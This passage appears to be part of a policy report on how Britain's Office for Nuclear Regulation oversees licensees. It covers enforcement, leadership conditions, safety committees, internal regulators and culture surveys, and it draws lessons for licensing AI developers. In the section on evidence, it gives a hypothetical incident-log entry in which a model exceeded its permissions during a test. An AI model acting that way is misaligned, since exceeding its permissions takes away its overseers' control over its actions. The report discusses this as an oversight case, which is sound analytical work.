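That last question matters for any licence that relies on the word "adequate". Suppose a failing could kill someone and the company has weakened but not abandoned its controls. Under the EMM, the starting point is a notice, a direction or another licence power if the company broke a precise rule, but a letter if it fell short of a goal that it could meet in several ways. Flexible wording such as "adequate" therefore tends to lead to a milder first response to the same danger. A poor inspection record or doubts about the company's commitment can raise the level of enforcement, and public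 interest considerations can raise or lower it.

Inspectors constantly give advice, which has no legal threshold. An enforcement letter states which legal duty the company has failed to meet and when ONR expects it to comply. Ignoring the letter is not an offence in itself, but it makes stronger action likely.

An inspector can serve an improvement notice on anyone the inspector believes is breaking a relevant legal provision, such as a licence condition, or has broken one in circumstances that make it likely the breach will continue or happen again. The notice sets out the breach, the remedy and the deadline. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal, but failing to comply with a valid notice is a crime. In 2026 ONR served two of these notices on EDF and two on a contractor over possible asbestos exposure at Torness power station in Scotland, a matter of workers' health rather than nuclear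 safety. It later extended the deadlines because both companies had made progress, according to nuclear-news' *Extensions to improvement notices following asbestos shortfalls at Torness* (2026). If an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, an inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice instead.

ONR does not have to meet a comparable test to issue a direction under the licence. Condition 31 obliges the licensee to shut down whatever ONR directs it to, within the period ONR sets, and to obtain consent before starting up again. The main limit on this very broad power is ONR's policy of acting in proportion to the risk.

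Prosecution requires much more. In England and Wales, ONR must have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and the prosecution must be in the public interest. In Scotland, the public prosecutor decides. Under general safety law, directors and managers can also be charged if their company's offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect. Among other circumstances, ONR expects to seek a prosecution when a breach creates significant risk and has continued despite warnings from employees, so a company that silences or ignores its staff makes its legal position worse.

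ONR may revoke a licence at any time after consulting the environmental regulator, and the Act sets almost no test for doing so. In practice, licensees usually start the process themselves, for example when they have finished cleaning up a site. Revoking a dangerous operator's licence would leave the radioactive material where it was. The company would remain responsible for it, and ONR could still give directions about the remaining radiation risks, but ONR considers this more limited and less flexible than control through the licence conditions. If an operator has become unsafe, a shutdown direction is usually better because it stops the work and keeps all 36 conditions in force.

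## What the nuclear licence demands of leadership, management and internal challenge

None of the 36 licence conditions explicitly requires a company to have a good safety culture. ONR tells its inspectors that Parliament has not prescribed safety culture in law, and ONR's *Safety leadership* states that the law does not explicitly codify leadership either. ONR addresses both indirectly, through conditions on training, competence, safety advice, management systems and resources.

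### Five conditions that bear on culture

| Condition | What the licensee must do | How ONR applies it to leadership and culture |
|---|---|---|
| 10, training | Arrange suitable training for everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety | Expects the training to cover how managers lead on safety |
| 12, competent persons | Ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people perform duties that may affect safety | Applies the same test to people who assess culture or challenge decisions |
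| 13, nuclear safety committee | Refer safety matters to a committee that includes at least one independent member | Expects the committee to consider culture, governance and staffing as well as plant |
| 17, management systems | Run management systems that "give due priority to safety" | Expects the systems to provide for assessing and improving culture, and for dealing with poor leadership |
| 36, organizational capability | Provide adequate money and staff, and control any change to structure or resources that may affect safety | Checks that the company has enough safety advisers and internal challengers |

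Condition 12 also requires the licensee to appoint authorized people to control certain operations, and ONR can stop any of them from doing so by notifying the licensee that the person is unfit. This power covers people who supervise operations, so it would not normally extend to a chief executive.

Condition 17 is the broadest of the five, since almost any decision could show whether safety had "due priority". ONR's *Management systems and quality management arrangements* (2025) recommends a single management system for all of a company's goals, so that safety conflicts less often with the others. It also calls for decision-making processes that respect and encourage people with divergent views.

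When inspectors examine culture itself, ONR mainly asks them to judge whether the licensee's approach to assessing and improving it is broadly consistent with good practice. A company that assessed its culture well, found it was poor and started a sensible improvement programme could therefore satisfy the inspector, at least for a while. Another might fall short despite an admirable culture because it had never assessed it.

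Suppose a plant manager moves two engineers to worse jobs after they object to restarting a reactor. No licence condition explicitly forbids this. ONR would have to argue that the company's management system failed to give due priority to safety, and the company would have plenty of room to dispute this. If the company then left the engineers' old posts empty, ONR would probably have an easier case under condition 36, because the company's own records should show whether it needs those posts.

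Directors have a personal reason to listen to objectors, because they too can be prosecuted. Courts have held that directors cannot escape liability by organising the company so that they stay ignorant, and a court can disqualify a convicted director from running companies.

### The four principles behind "adequate"

ONR's inspectors use four of its Safety Assessment Principles to judge whether a company's arrangements for leadership and management are adequate. ONR's *Leadership and Management for Safety Reviews* (2022) breaks these principles down into desired outcomes.

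Under the leadership principle, directors and managers at every level should focus the organization on high standards of safety. The desired outcomes include clear ownership of safety, open reporting, and rewards that discourage complacency and encourage people to identify risks. Staff should feel they have a say. The board should be able to hold executives to account, which requires good information about safety and a willingness to question it.

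A capable organization has enough people and money, knows where it is vulnerable and plans for the departure of key staff. It sets a standard of competence for each safety role and can tell whether the person in the role meets it. It also preserves knowledge, for example by reviewing significant events in its history so that later employees learn from them.

Decisions should be "informed, rational, objective, transparent and prudent". The company needs a process for exposing and resolving conflicts between safety and business goals, and should choose the cautious option when uncertain. Key decisions, including the board's, should face independent challenge. Managers should monitor indicators that give early warning of danger, and give more weight to those tied to the plant's operating rules than to counts of people trained or audits finished.

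Under the learning principle, ONR wants the board, each facility and each project to seek lessons from inside and outside the company and be able to explain what they have learned. Any change should be based on an understanding of why the problem exists.

For a periodic review, inspectors collect evidence such as incident reports, staff surveys and their own visit notes, and sort it under these four headings. They then debate the results with colleagues who know the site. The findings shape future inspections and can influence the site's regulatory attention level, ONR's published grade of how much regulatory effort a site needs. The review has no pass mark, and missing one of the outcomes is not in itself an offence.

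The first outcome on the list closely follows the IAEA definition of safety culture, which ONR elsewhere criticizes as incomplete. The wording may change when ONR publishes its revised principles.

### The baseline and the controlling mind

To show that it has enough staff, a company must first work out how many it needs and for what. It records this in its nuclear baseline, which ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) defines as a demonstration that the company's structure, staffing and competences are sufficient to manage nuclear safety. The baseline should include every post that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, even if the effect might not appear for years.

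The baseline must justify the organization's size and shape rather than assume that the existing ones are right. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide to inspecting organizational capability, also tells inspectors to check not only that each post is filled but that the person in it can realistically do the job to the required standard in the time available. Signs of trouble include persistent shortages, long appointments of people not yet qualified, delayed maintenance, and safety improvements with nobody assigned to them.

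The baseline includes what ONR calls core safety capability: the knowledge, experience and resources a licensee must keep within its own organization to stay in control of safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) describes direct employment as generally the most secure way to do this. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company and contractors who work under the licensee's procedures much as employees do. However, the parent must not be able to recall its staff in a way that leaves a gap.

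A licensee may contract out much of its other work, provided it remains an "intelligent customer" that knows when it needs outside work, can specify and supervise that work, and can judge the result. If a consultancy prepares a safety case, for example, the licensee must be able to tell whether the consultants are qualified and whether their method and data are sound. It doesn't need to be able to repeat the detailed analysis, but it should understand the argument well enough to lead its presentation to ONR.

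ONR links this expectation to past failures, saying that decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems in building the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010.

The licensee must also be the "controlling mind" of its site. The phrase is not in the five conditions; ONR takes it from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. ONR bases the expectation on the licensee's legal responsibility for compliance, which the licensee cannot delegate. The licensee must be able to make and carry out its own safety decisions without undue interference from a parent company, and it must have enough money to meet its duties.

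A parent can weaken that control by freezing recruitment across the group or cutting the subsidiary's budget, even if it gives no orders about safety. ONR therefore expects licensees to assess how a parent's decisions affect safety, and it tells inspectors to pursue unexplained signs of underfunding even where a third party controls the budget. But the licence binds the subsidiary, so ONR's most direct remedy is to restrict what the subsidiary does on the site.

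### Permission to reorganize

Condition 36 treats a change to the organization much as other conditions treat a change to a reactor. The company must classify the change by its significance for safety, justify it in writing and, where appropriate, send the justification to ONR. Licensees usually have four categories:

- Category 1 covers wholesale reorganization and changes that might undermine the basis on which ONR granted the licence. ONR expects the company's procedures to forbid such a change until ONR has formally agreed to it.
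- For Category 2, the company writes to ONR at least 20 working days before the change. If ONR decides to review the proposal, the company must wait for its agreement.
- Categories 3 and 4 go into a register that inspectors can sample. ONR can still call one in for review.

The company chooses the category by how badly the change could affect safety if it were poorly planned or carried out. It may not count the precautions it intends to take. Otherwise, it could put almost any reorganization in a low category by promising to manage it well.

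Changes to the board and the executive team fall under the same procedure. ONR's warning about splitting large projects also applies here, where ONR calls the practice "salami slicing". Replacing one post holder with another on the same terms does not normally count as an organizational change.

*Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) gives companies some help in meeting these requirements. It is the latest edition of an industry guide from the Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior executives from British nuclear companies. In its 2024 guidance, ONR told inspectors to accept arrangements consistent with the industry's guidance as sufficient for compliance. This makes the meaning of "adequate" much clearer, but it also means that licensees help write the standard by which ONR judges them. ONR has a seat on the working group that maintains the industry's guidance.

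### The nuclear safety committee

The committee required by condition 13 can meet only if at least five members are present, including an independent member. ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference before the company forms it, and can have a member removed by notifying the company that it disagrees with the appointment. The company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days.

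To count as independent, a member must not benefit from the licensee except through the committee fee. This excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. ONR allows retired staff to serve, but not as the only independent member. It also allows people from a sister company if the balance of members keeps the committee independent.

The licence sets a low minimum, since it would permit a committee of six employees and one outsider. In practice, ONR expects more, including a balance of internal and independent members and internal members who feel able to challenge their employer.

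The committee only gives advice. ONR does not want the company to require the committee's approval for anything, because that would confuse the committee's role with that of the managers responsible for the decision. The committee may still advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. ONR also wants the committee to consider matters beyond individual safety cases, such as outsourcing, the company's culture and significant changes in workforce size.

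A company may reject the committee's advice, but if it intends to do so, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects managers to record those reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair.

Condition 13 refers to "any advice", but ONR's guidance reserves the word for points that, if ignored, could seriously harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. The company can reject the committee's other points without notifying ONR. A timid committee might therefore present a serious warning as an observation, which would spare the company from having to notify ONR if it rejected the warning. The minutes offer some protection, because ONR receives them anyway and can ask why a worrying remark did not become advice.

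### The internal regulator

A committee that meets occasionally cannot watch a site every day. ONR ordinarily expects a licensee to have an internal regulator as well, a team of its own employees that inspects the company's work and challenges its decisions. No licence condition mentions such a team, and the expectation comes from ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), which allows a company to use another function with similar capabilities instead.

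ONR distinguishes challenge from advice. A safety adviser helps a manager plan the work and may have a stake in it, while a challenger makes the manager explain and justify the decision. ONR considers challengers independent if they have no line responsibility for the activity, have no vested interest in it and did not help develop the decision. An engineer who helped write a maintenance plan should therefore not review it later, even after moving to the internal regulator's team.

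Inspectors also look at the team's position in the company. It should report directly to the most senior nuclear safety director, and have access to the board through that person. It should also have access to every area relevant to nuclear safety. ONR wants the challengers to be clearly separate from the advisers who support line managers, and to have enough standing for directors to take them seriously.

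This reporting line is weak because safety advisers also have a formal line to the director accountable for nuclear safety, so the same person may oversee both the advice and the people who are supposed to find fault with it. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a voluntary industry guide, includes a model mandate that lets the oversight team go anywhere and speak to anyone. The team can also bypass the director and take an unresolved concern to the chief executive or a nominated board member, though the guide describes the need to do so as highly unusual.

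If managers reject the internal regulator's findings, the consequences mostly stay within the company. ONR suggests that companies consider a formal process for "letters of safety concern". Managers would have to answer each letter and record their reasons if they decided not to act. Condition 13 requires the company to notify ONR when it rejects the committee's advice, but no equivalent clause covers the internal regulator. ONR may still find out, because it reads internal regulators' reports and the industry guide encourages confidential exchanges between them and ONR.

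The two guides differ on whether the team can block a decision. ONR says the team should be able to advise managers to halt work, and also looks for arrangements under which significant steps, such as returning a plant to service, need the team's agreement. The industry guide describes a process called "concurrence", in which the team gives an objective view and the responsible manager takes it into account but makes the final decision. A company that followed only the industry guide could restart a plant over its internal regulator's objection.

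The team is also hard to staff. Challengers must know the plant well enough to be credible, and most people learn this by working in operations. The Safety Directors Forum encourages larger companies to move challengers back into operational jobs from time to time so that they don't become stale. This probably improves their understanding, but someone who expects to work for a plant manager next year has a reason to challenge that manager less firmly now.

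A strong internal regulator lets ONR direct its inspectors elsewhere, and the industry guide presents this as a benefit to the company. If the internal regulator is weaker than it looks, both the company and ONR will be relying on checks that nobody is making properly.

### A proposed cut in safety staff

Suppose the licensee of a nuclear power station wants to save money by cutting its safety department from 90 posts to 60. The department writes safety cases and advises plant managers. It also includes an internal regulator of eight people, which would lose two of them.

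The company should raise the plan with ONR early, when managers have made fewer promises to shareholders and can change their minds more easily. If a redundancy programme triggers a statutory consultation period, ONR expects discussions with the company to have begun before that period starts.

Next the company compares the plan with its baseline. It might find that 20 of the 30 posts are on the baseline and that two of the people leaving are the only ones who fully understand the safety case for the spent fuel store. If the company hired them back as consultants, it would have to show that it still had someone competent to judge their work.

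The company then assigns a category. It cannot treat the plan as ten separate cuts of three posts, or choose a lower category by arguing that new software will make up for the lost staff. Losing a third of the department might well belong in Category 1, and ONR expects companies to choose the higher category in borderline cases. In this example, the company chooses Category 2 and an independent check supports the choice.

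The detailed risk assessment that follows has to cover both the smaller department and the transition, when experienced people are leaving and their successors are still learning. ONR advises consulting the staff affected, since they often know things about their work that aren't in any job description. The company should also consider morale and culture, because people who fear for their jobs may be slower to report bad news, although this is hard to quantify.

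The internal regulator would normally review such a proposal, but it has a vested interest in this one because the plan would abolish two of its own posts. The company could ask a qualified reviewer from another licensee to examine those cuts.

The safety committee then considers the plan and advises the company to keep the two fuel store specialists until it has trained replacements. Without them the company might breach condition 36, so this counts as advice in ONR's strict sense. The board rejects the advice because of the cost. It must now notify ONR and explain its decision in writing, which would be uncomfortable if its only reason were the savings.

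After the company submits the plan, ONR has at least 20 working days to decide whether to review it. Given the committee's warning, it very likely would. If it does, the company's own procedures require the company to wait for ONR's agreement, which ONR might give on condition that the specialists stay for another year.

If the company went ahead anyway, ONR could use its statutory power under condition 36 to direct the company to halt the change, which could then resume only with ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely, but the threat of it presumably makes companies more willing to negotiate beforehand.

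The company would probably make an approved cut in stages. The board would monitor signs of strain such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs. If the possible consequences were serious, the company might keep the ability to reverse the cut. Afterwards it would review whether the smaller department worked as planned.

The same company could also shrink from 90 people to 60 by not replacing those who leave. Nobody would have to propose a reorganization, so there might be no single decision for the committee or ONR to examine. To catch such cases, ONR expects licensees to assess long-standing vacancies as possible organizational changes and to review the cumulative effect of small changes. This still depends on somebody noticing that the posts are empty, and the people most likely to notice may be among those who left.

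## The evidence a licensing body could require

A licensing body could judge how an AI developer is run by asking for documents, records of past decisions, incident logs and the views of staff. ONR uses all of these. Each can reveal something the others miss, but a company could manipulate any of them to look better than it is.

### The application dossier

An applicant for a British nuclear licence submits a dossier about itself as well as its plant. ONR expects the dossier to cover the company's structure, governance, resources and training, and its arrangements for independent challenge. The main organizational document is the safety management prospectus, in which the applicant explains how it will manage safety and which people and systems it will rely on. The prospectus usually maps each licence condition to the procedure that meets it. Some procedures can follow later, but those for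 eight of the 36 conditions, including all five that bear on culture, must be ready when the company applies.

An AI developer's prospectus could name the person who can stop a release, list the posts needed to test models and protect their weights, and describe what happens when someone objects. The regulator would need very little access, because the company would write the document itself. For the same reason, a prospectus is the easiest evidence to fake, since a consultant could write one for a company that had no intention of following it. A poor prospectus is more informative than a good one, because a company that can't explain who decides whether a model is safe to release probably hasn't settled the question. ONR also tests the paperwork through shadow working, a trial period in which the applicant works as if it already held the licence.

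### Decisions, objections and incidents

Records of past decisions are harder to fake, because most were made before anyone was thinking about an assessment. For each recent release, an assessor could ask who objected, what they wanted, who answered them and what changed. The prospectus of the large company imagined earlier would look excellent, but the company's records would show what happened to the last two people who objected.

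If a company has no record of rejecting safety advice, its managers may accept sound advice, or its advisers may have learned to offer only what managers will accept. To tell which, an assessor would have to read drafts and internal messages as well as final minutes, and would see trade secrets in the process. Managers who expected this could move their arguments to phone calls. The assessor should therefore choose which decisions to examine, using something the company can't edit, such as public release dates, and then talk to the people who lost the argument.

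Other documents show priorities less directly. ONR lists job adverts, appraisal forms, disciplinary data and reward policies among the papers a culture assessor might read. An AI developer's appraisal forms could show, for instance, that it often promotes people for launching products but has never done so for delaying one.

Incident logs show what a company notices and how fast it responds. An AI developer's log might record that a model exceeded its permissions during a test, or that an engineer switched off a safeguard to meet a deadline. The assessor would need the original entries, because a summary can hide how long a fault went unfixed. The company could improve its figures by grading incidents as minor or by making reports tedious to file, so a low count may mean that few incidents happened or that few were reported.

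Complaints made outside the company can help show whether employees trust its internal process for raising concerns. American nuclear workers can take concerns, called "allegations", to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear activities. A sharp rise in allegations could suggest that workers no longer trust the plant's own process or feel safe using it, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). An AI regulator could use complaints in the same way if employees had a protected way to reach it.

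### Surveys, interviews and observation

In its 2025 guide to culture assessment, ONR recommends starting with a survey and then using interviews and other methods to explain the results. ONR considers a survey alone unlikely to be good enough in most cases, unless the survey follows up an earlier, fuller assessment.

A survey can reach nearly all staff and reveal differences between groups. It might show that an AI developer's safety researchers trust senior leaders much less than its product staff do. The assessor needs a complete staff list and a credible promise of anonymity. A manager can skew the results by telling staff how much depends on the survey, and people who doubt the promise of anonymity may not reply.

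Missing replies can make a survey's results more uncertain than the usual margin of error suggests. For a workforce of 1,000, ONR gives 400 respondents as the ideal sample for a 5% margin of error at 99% confidence. That calculation assumes a random sample. Suppose instead that the company invites all 1,000 people, 400 choose to reply and 80% of those are favourable. The assessor then knows that 320 employees are favourable but knows nothing about the 600 who didn't reply. The true favourable share could be anywhere from 32%, if all 600 are unfavourable, to 92%, if all are favourable. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't show where. ONR regards a completion rate above 30% as adequate when a company surveys its whole workforce. At exactly 30%, the same calculation gives a range from 24% to 94%.

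Interviews can explain a survey result and reach some of the people who didn't reply. As a rough guide, ONR suggests that 16 individual interviews or eight focus groups may be enough for an experienced assessor, who should continue until further conversations stop producing new insights. An organization with several sites may need more. ONR warns against relying only on volunteers, because people who don't come forward often hold especially valuable views. Focus groups normally have six to 12 members, and people of the same grade may speak more honestly together than in front of a superior.

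At an AI developer, the assessor would need to choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present, and include some former employees. Confidentiality agreements would have to allow these interviews. A company could still rehearse its staff, but the assessor would have reason to suspect this if many of them described a decision in the same words.

Observation means watching people work, for example at a meeting where they decide whether to release a model. ONR gives its inspectors a list of 25 leadership behaviours to look for, such as seeking out sceptics, explaining the basis of a safety decision and admitting one's own mistakes. An observer can see whether a junior researcher interrupts a vice-president and what happens next. One good meeting is weak evidence, because people know they are being watched and may behave better than usual. Repeated visits make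 that harder to keep up, but they take a lot of the assessor's time.

ONR wants companies to assess themselves fully at least every five years and commission an independent assessment at least every ten, with a short survey or similar check each year. Ten years would be far too long for AI developers, some of which are younger than that. Independent assessors should also be "culturally distinct" from the company, because insiders share the assumptions the assessment is meant to uncover. Such assessors could be hard to find in AI, where many who understand the work have been employed by one of a few competing laboratories.

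### How ONR turns the evidence into a judgement

ONR brings such material together in its leadership and management reviews, which follow a method borrowed from social research:

1. **Collect the sources.** An inspector assembles a pack from the company's documents and ONR's own files. The pack should draw on all kinds of contact with the company, including inspections that had nothing to do with leadership.
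2. **Code the text.** The inspector, alone or with a small team, reads everything more than once and labels passages. The labels fall under ONR's four principles for leadership and management, which the review template divides into 14 categories.
3. **Draw out the findings.** The inspector groups the labelled passages, looks for patterns and for evidence against them, and drafts an account of the company's strengths and problems.
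4. **Debate the findings.** Inspectors who know the site challenge the draft at a meeting that lasts between half a day and a day.
5. **Change the inspection plan.** The meeting proposes inspections to add, alter or drop.

Suppose the evidence pack for an AI developer contained a message that read "the testers want two more weeks, they can have three days". An inspector might label it "challenge and questioning" and then look for occasions when testers got the time they asked for. If there were several, the message might be an exception. If there were none, the inspector could propose looking more closely at how the company schedules its tests.

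This method lets a colleague trace a conclusion back to the passages behind it, but it does not ensure that two inspectors would reach the same conclusion. ONR allows one inspector to do all the coding, and the colleagues at the meeting may share that inspector's opinion of the company. A rough judgement may be good enough for the method's main purpose, which is to decide where inspectors should go next, but refusing a licence would require more than that.

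Because inspectors notice small things every week but reviews happen only periodically, ONR has developed nine "warning flags" for collecting minor observations that would not justify action on their own. *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024) traces part of the idea to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold back the coolant. One contributing factor was that the NRC had not put together information already available to it.

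The nine flags are:

- complacency and overconfidence
- compromised decision-making
- defensive or overly friendly relations with the regulator
- deviation from standards
- failure to share knowledge with other organizations
- poorly managed change
- missed learning
- inconsistent leadership
- lack of engagement among staff

Most of the flags would apply to an AI developer with little change. An inspector might record a missed safety test under "deviation from standards", and a refusal to compare security practices with other laboratories under "failure to share knowledge". Each flag also has a positive version, so inspectors can record good signs.

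ONR tried the flags with a team of about 20 people, who covered two licensees' sites and recorded around 30 observations a month. After six months, five inspectors sorted the observations under the flags and looked for patterns. Some flags had attracted no observations, which made the team question both its inspections and the relevance of those flags. A second trial used the flags to guide a dedicated culture inspection at one licensee.

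The trials showed that inspectors could use the flags and found them helpful. The trials did not test whether a company with more flags later has more accidents. When ONR circulated the draft guidance, some commenters asked how inspectors would avoid bias and whether they had the right skills.

### Access, and the risk of gaming

What an assessor can learn depends on what the company has to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company.

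A similar scale would suit evidence about culture. At the low end, an assessor might read the prospectus and interview people the company put forward. A stronger assessment would let the assessor choose the interviewees and search the release records. At the top, the assessor would have standing access to incident logs and internal messages, and could check that nobody had altered them. A licensing body that wanted to withstand deception would need something close to this, though it would considerably reduce confidentiality. Employees might also write less candidly if they knew a regulator could read their messages.

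How a survey is used also affects how honestly people answer it. A nuclear licensee that uses a survey mainly to improve itself has some reason to want honest answers. But if an AI developer's licence depended on its score, managers would have a reason to coach their staff, and employees who owned shares would have a reason to answer generously. Employees would also know the questions after a year or two.

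Comparing sources is probably the best defence. If staff say almost unanimously that they would challenge an unsafe decision, but two years of release records contain no challenge, the comparison reveals a possible gap between what staff say and what they do, which neither source would show alone. ONR's first flag applies here, since Sugden warns that a full set of green performance indicators does not necessarily mean that a company is managing its risks.

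### The nuclear industry's culture survey

ONR found that some culture surveys in the nuclear industry had not been rigorously tested, so nobody could be sure what they measured. The IAEA's model divides safety culture into dimensions, each with its own attributes, but researchers found that several attributes did not relate to their assigned dimension. ONR still accepts the model as a framework for an assessment but warns that surveys based on its structure may not be valid.

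It therefore commissioned the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory from researchers at the University of Manchester. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues describe how they built it in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed ten experts, then 15 people at eight nuclear licensees. Fourteen employees and contractors completed a draft while saying aloud what each question brought to mind. Many said their answers depended on which managers a question referred to, so the researchers asked about senior leaders and line managers separately.

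The resulting draft had 90 questions. The researchers cut these to 68 based on a survey of 952 people at eight licensees, then to 60 based on a second survey, in April 2023, of 3,480 people at 15 licensees. ONR states that all 17 licensees then operating in Great Britain took part in the research, although neither survey covered all of them. The final version has six dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5.

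| Dimension | What it asks about | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Whether top managers talk about safety, act consistently and listen | 3.77 |
| Line management | The same, for a worker's own manager | 4.12 |
| Immersion | Whether staff feel valued and engaged with safety | 3.79 |
| Accountability | Whether the company deals with unsafe behaviour, and does so fairly | 3.44 |
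| Challenge | Whether staff question unsafe practices and notice small warning signs | 4.40 |
| Reporting | Whether staff feel safe raising concerns, expect action and follow rules they understand | 3.80 |

Nuclear workers gave high marks for challenge, but their confidence that the company would act on a concern, one part of the reporting dimension, averaged only 3.44. A similar survey might help an AI regulator identify a developer where many people are willing to object but too few managers are willing to respond.

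Siegl and colleagues checked whether answers to the survey grouped into the six dimensions the model predicted. The fit was 0.92 on two standard measures, above the 0.90 they wanted, and 0.06 on a third, the highest they would accept. Together, the six dimensions accounted for 48% of the variation in how staff rated their organization's safety performance and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own. But the same people supplied both the culture scores and the performance ratings, so a generally contented employee would rate both higher.

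A more independent check used 186 ratings by 67 ONR inspectors. Organizations that inspectors rated highly for safety performance scored significantly better on all six dimensions than those they rated poorly. The survey distinguished high performers from middling ones on only three dimensions. An inspector's rating is also still an opinion, and may be influenced by the same impressions of the company that its staff have.

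Siegl and colleagues left out accident and incident figures because serious events are rare and companies record the others differently. They also worried that a site's reporting culture and its relationship with the regulator would distort any comparison. The inventory's results therefore match what staff and inspectors think about safety, but nobody has yet shown that they predict incidents. Still, more than half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites adopted the inventory in its first year, according to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026). The researchers say it would need further testing before other industries used it, so an AI regulator could not adopt it as it stands.

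### Whether culture scores predict safety

The study of American nuclear plants by Morrow and colleagues comes closer to testing whether survey answers predict later performance. In the summer of 2010, an online survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those in the country. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

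Plants with better culture scores did better on six of the measures in the same year and on seven in the following year. The significant correlations for the overall score ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 a perfect one. Squaring them shows that culture and performance share roughly 7% to 20% of their variation. This is useful for studying a group of plants but a weak basis for judging any one of them.

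Plants that scored higher on safety culture tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns (−0.27), fewer allegations to the NRC (−0.36) and less intense NRC oversight (−0.30) a year later. The strongest link was with chemical impurities in the plant's systems (−0.45), which may indicate careless upkeep. The overall score did not significantly predict the next year's rate of human error, and it was unrelated to workplace accidents in both years. Major nuclear accidents are too rare for the score to be tested against them.

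Thirteen significant results out of 22 are far more than chance would normally produce, but they don't show that culture caused the performance. Workers at a struggling plant may rate its culture lower because they know about its problems, and those problems may well continue into the next year. The study did not adjust the 2011 results for each plant's 2010 performance. Some of the measures also depended on inspectors' judgement.

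Staff agreed almost unanimously with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" (an average of 6.54 out of 7), but their answers were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Questions designed for AI companies could have the same problem, because people may find it easier to endorse their own good intentions than to report what their colleagues and managers do.

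Other industries show links of similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite one pooled analysis in which culture correlated with accidents at 0.22 across 25 studies of past accidents and 0.35 across six that followed workers forward in time. Another, covering 11 studies of injury rates, found −0.24. The signs differ because researchers score accidents in different directions. But one five-year study found that workers' perceptions of safety did not directly predict the next year's accidents. Those perceptions affected motivation, which affected behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents.

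### What a bad result would mean

Even a fairly accurate assessment would wrongly flag many companies. Suppose that 30% of developers are poorly run, and that an assessment catches 70% of these but also flags 20% of the others. Applied to 100 developers, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly run | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Others | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

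Of the 35 flagged developers, 21 (60%) are poorly run. If the regulator refused a licence to every flagged developer, two in five refusals would be mistakes. About 14% of the developers that passed would also be poorly run. These figures depend on how common bad management is. If only 10% of developers were poorly run, only 28% of those flagged by the same assessment would be poorly run.

These error rates are invented, and the AI industry is too small to measure real ones. Suppose there were ten frontier developers, three of them poorly run, and the assessment caught two of the three. The standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 9% to 99%. A study like the American one would also have too few companies. With ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and Morrow and colleagues found none that strong between culture and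 performance at 63 sites. They describe an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same problem. Its correlations were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

Assessing the same ten companies every year would add little new evidence, because each company's result would largely repeat the previous year's. Surveying thousands of employees would make each company's score more precise but would still leave only ten companies to compare. Researchers would also need an agreed measure of safety performance to test the scores against. American nuclear plants have reported standard figures for years, but AI developers have no equivalent. The most serious harms might happen once or never, so a poorly run developer could have a clean record throughout any study.

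A regulator could still act on a poor assessment by inspecting the company more closely, since a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken refusal. To refuse or withdraw a licence, it would need specific facts that the company could contest, such as a security post left empty for a year or a release that went ahead over an objection nobody answered.

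## Sellafield: what closer regulatory attention has and has not changed

ONR already responds to a worrying assessment mainly by inspecting more closely. It grades every licensed site by how much regulatory effort it needs. Sellafield, a huge nuclear site on the coast of north-west England, has spent years in the grades that call for more effort. By late 2026 Sellafield Ltd, the licence holder, had satisfied ONR on physical security and made progress on cyber security. It was still struggling to learn from near misses and to show that it had enough staff.

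### The three attention levels

ONR calls these grades regulatory attention levels and defines them in its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025). A site in routine attention needs only ONR's normal effort. A site in enhanced attention gets more because of its performance or because it poses a particular technical challenge. Significantly enhanced attention, the highest level, is for sites with a long-standing problem, an especially large risk, fundamental shortcomings or a record of leaving serious issues unresolved. ONR may also use it after refocusing its strategy on one outcome, such as removing hazards from Sellafield faster.

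The level therefore shows how much work ONR has to do, which is not the same as how well the company behaves. Sellafield's Analytical Services, for example, reached the highest level because its building is past its design life, which even an excellent safety culture could not have prevented. The site will need laboratory analysis beyond 2070, but the company could not guarantee that the building would still be working after 2040.

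ONR reviews the levels every year, based on each site's performance over the previous 12 months. It once gave each site a single level but now sets separate levels for different purposes, such as safety and security. It can also grade parts of a large site separately. ONR bases each level on a set of indicators, and it advises inspectors that a poor score on one of them may justify extra work even if the site stays in routine attention.

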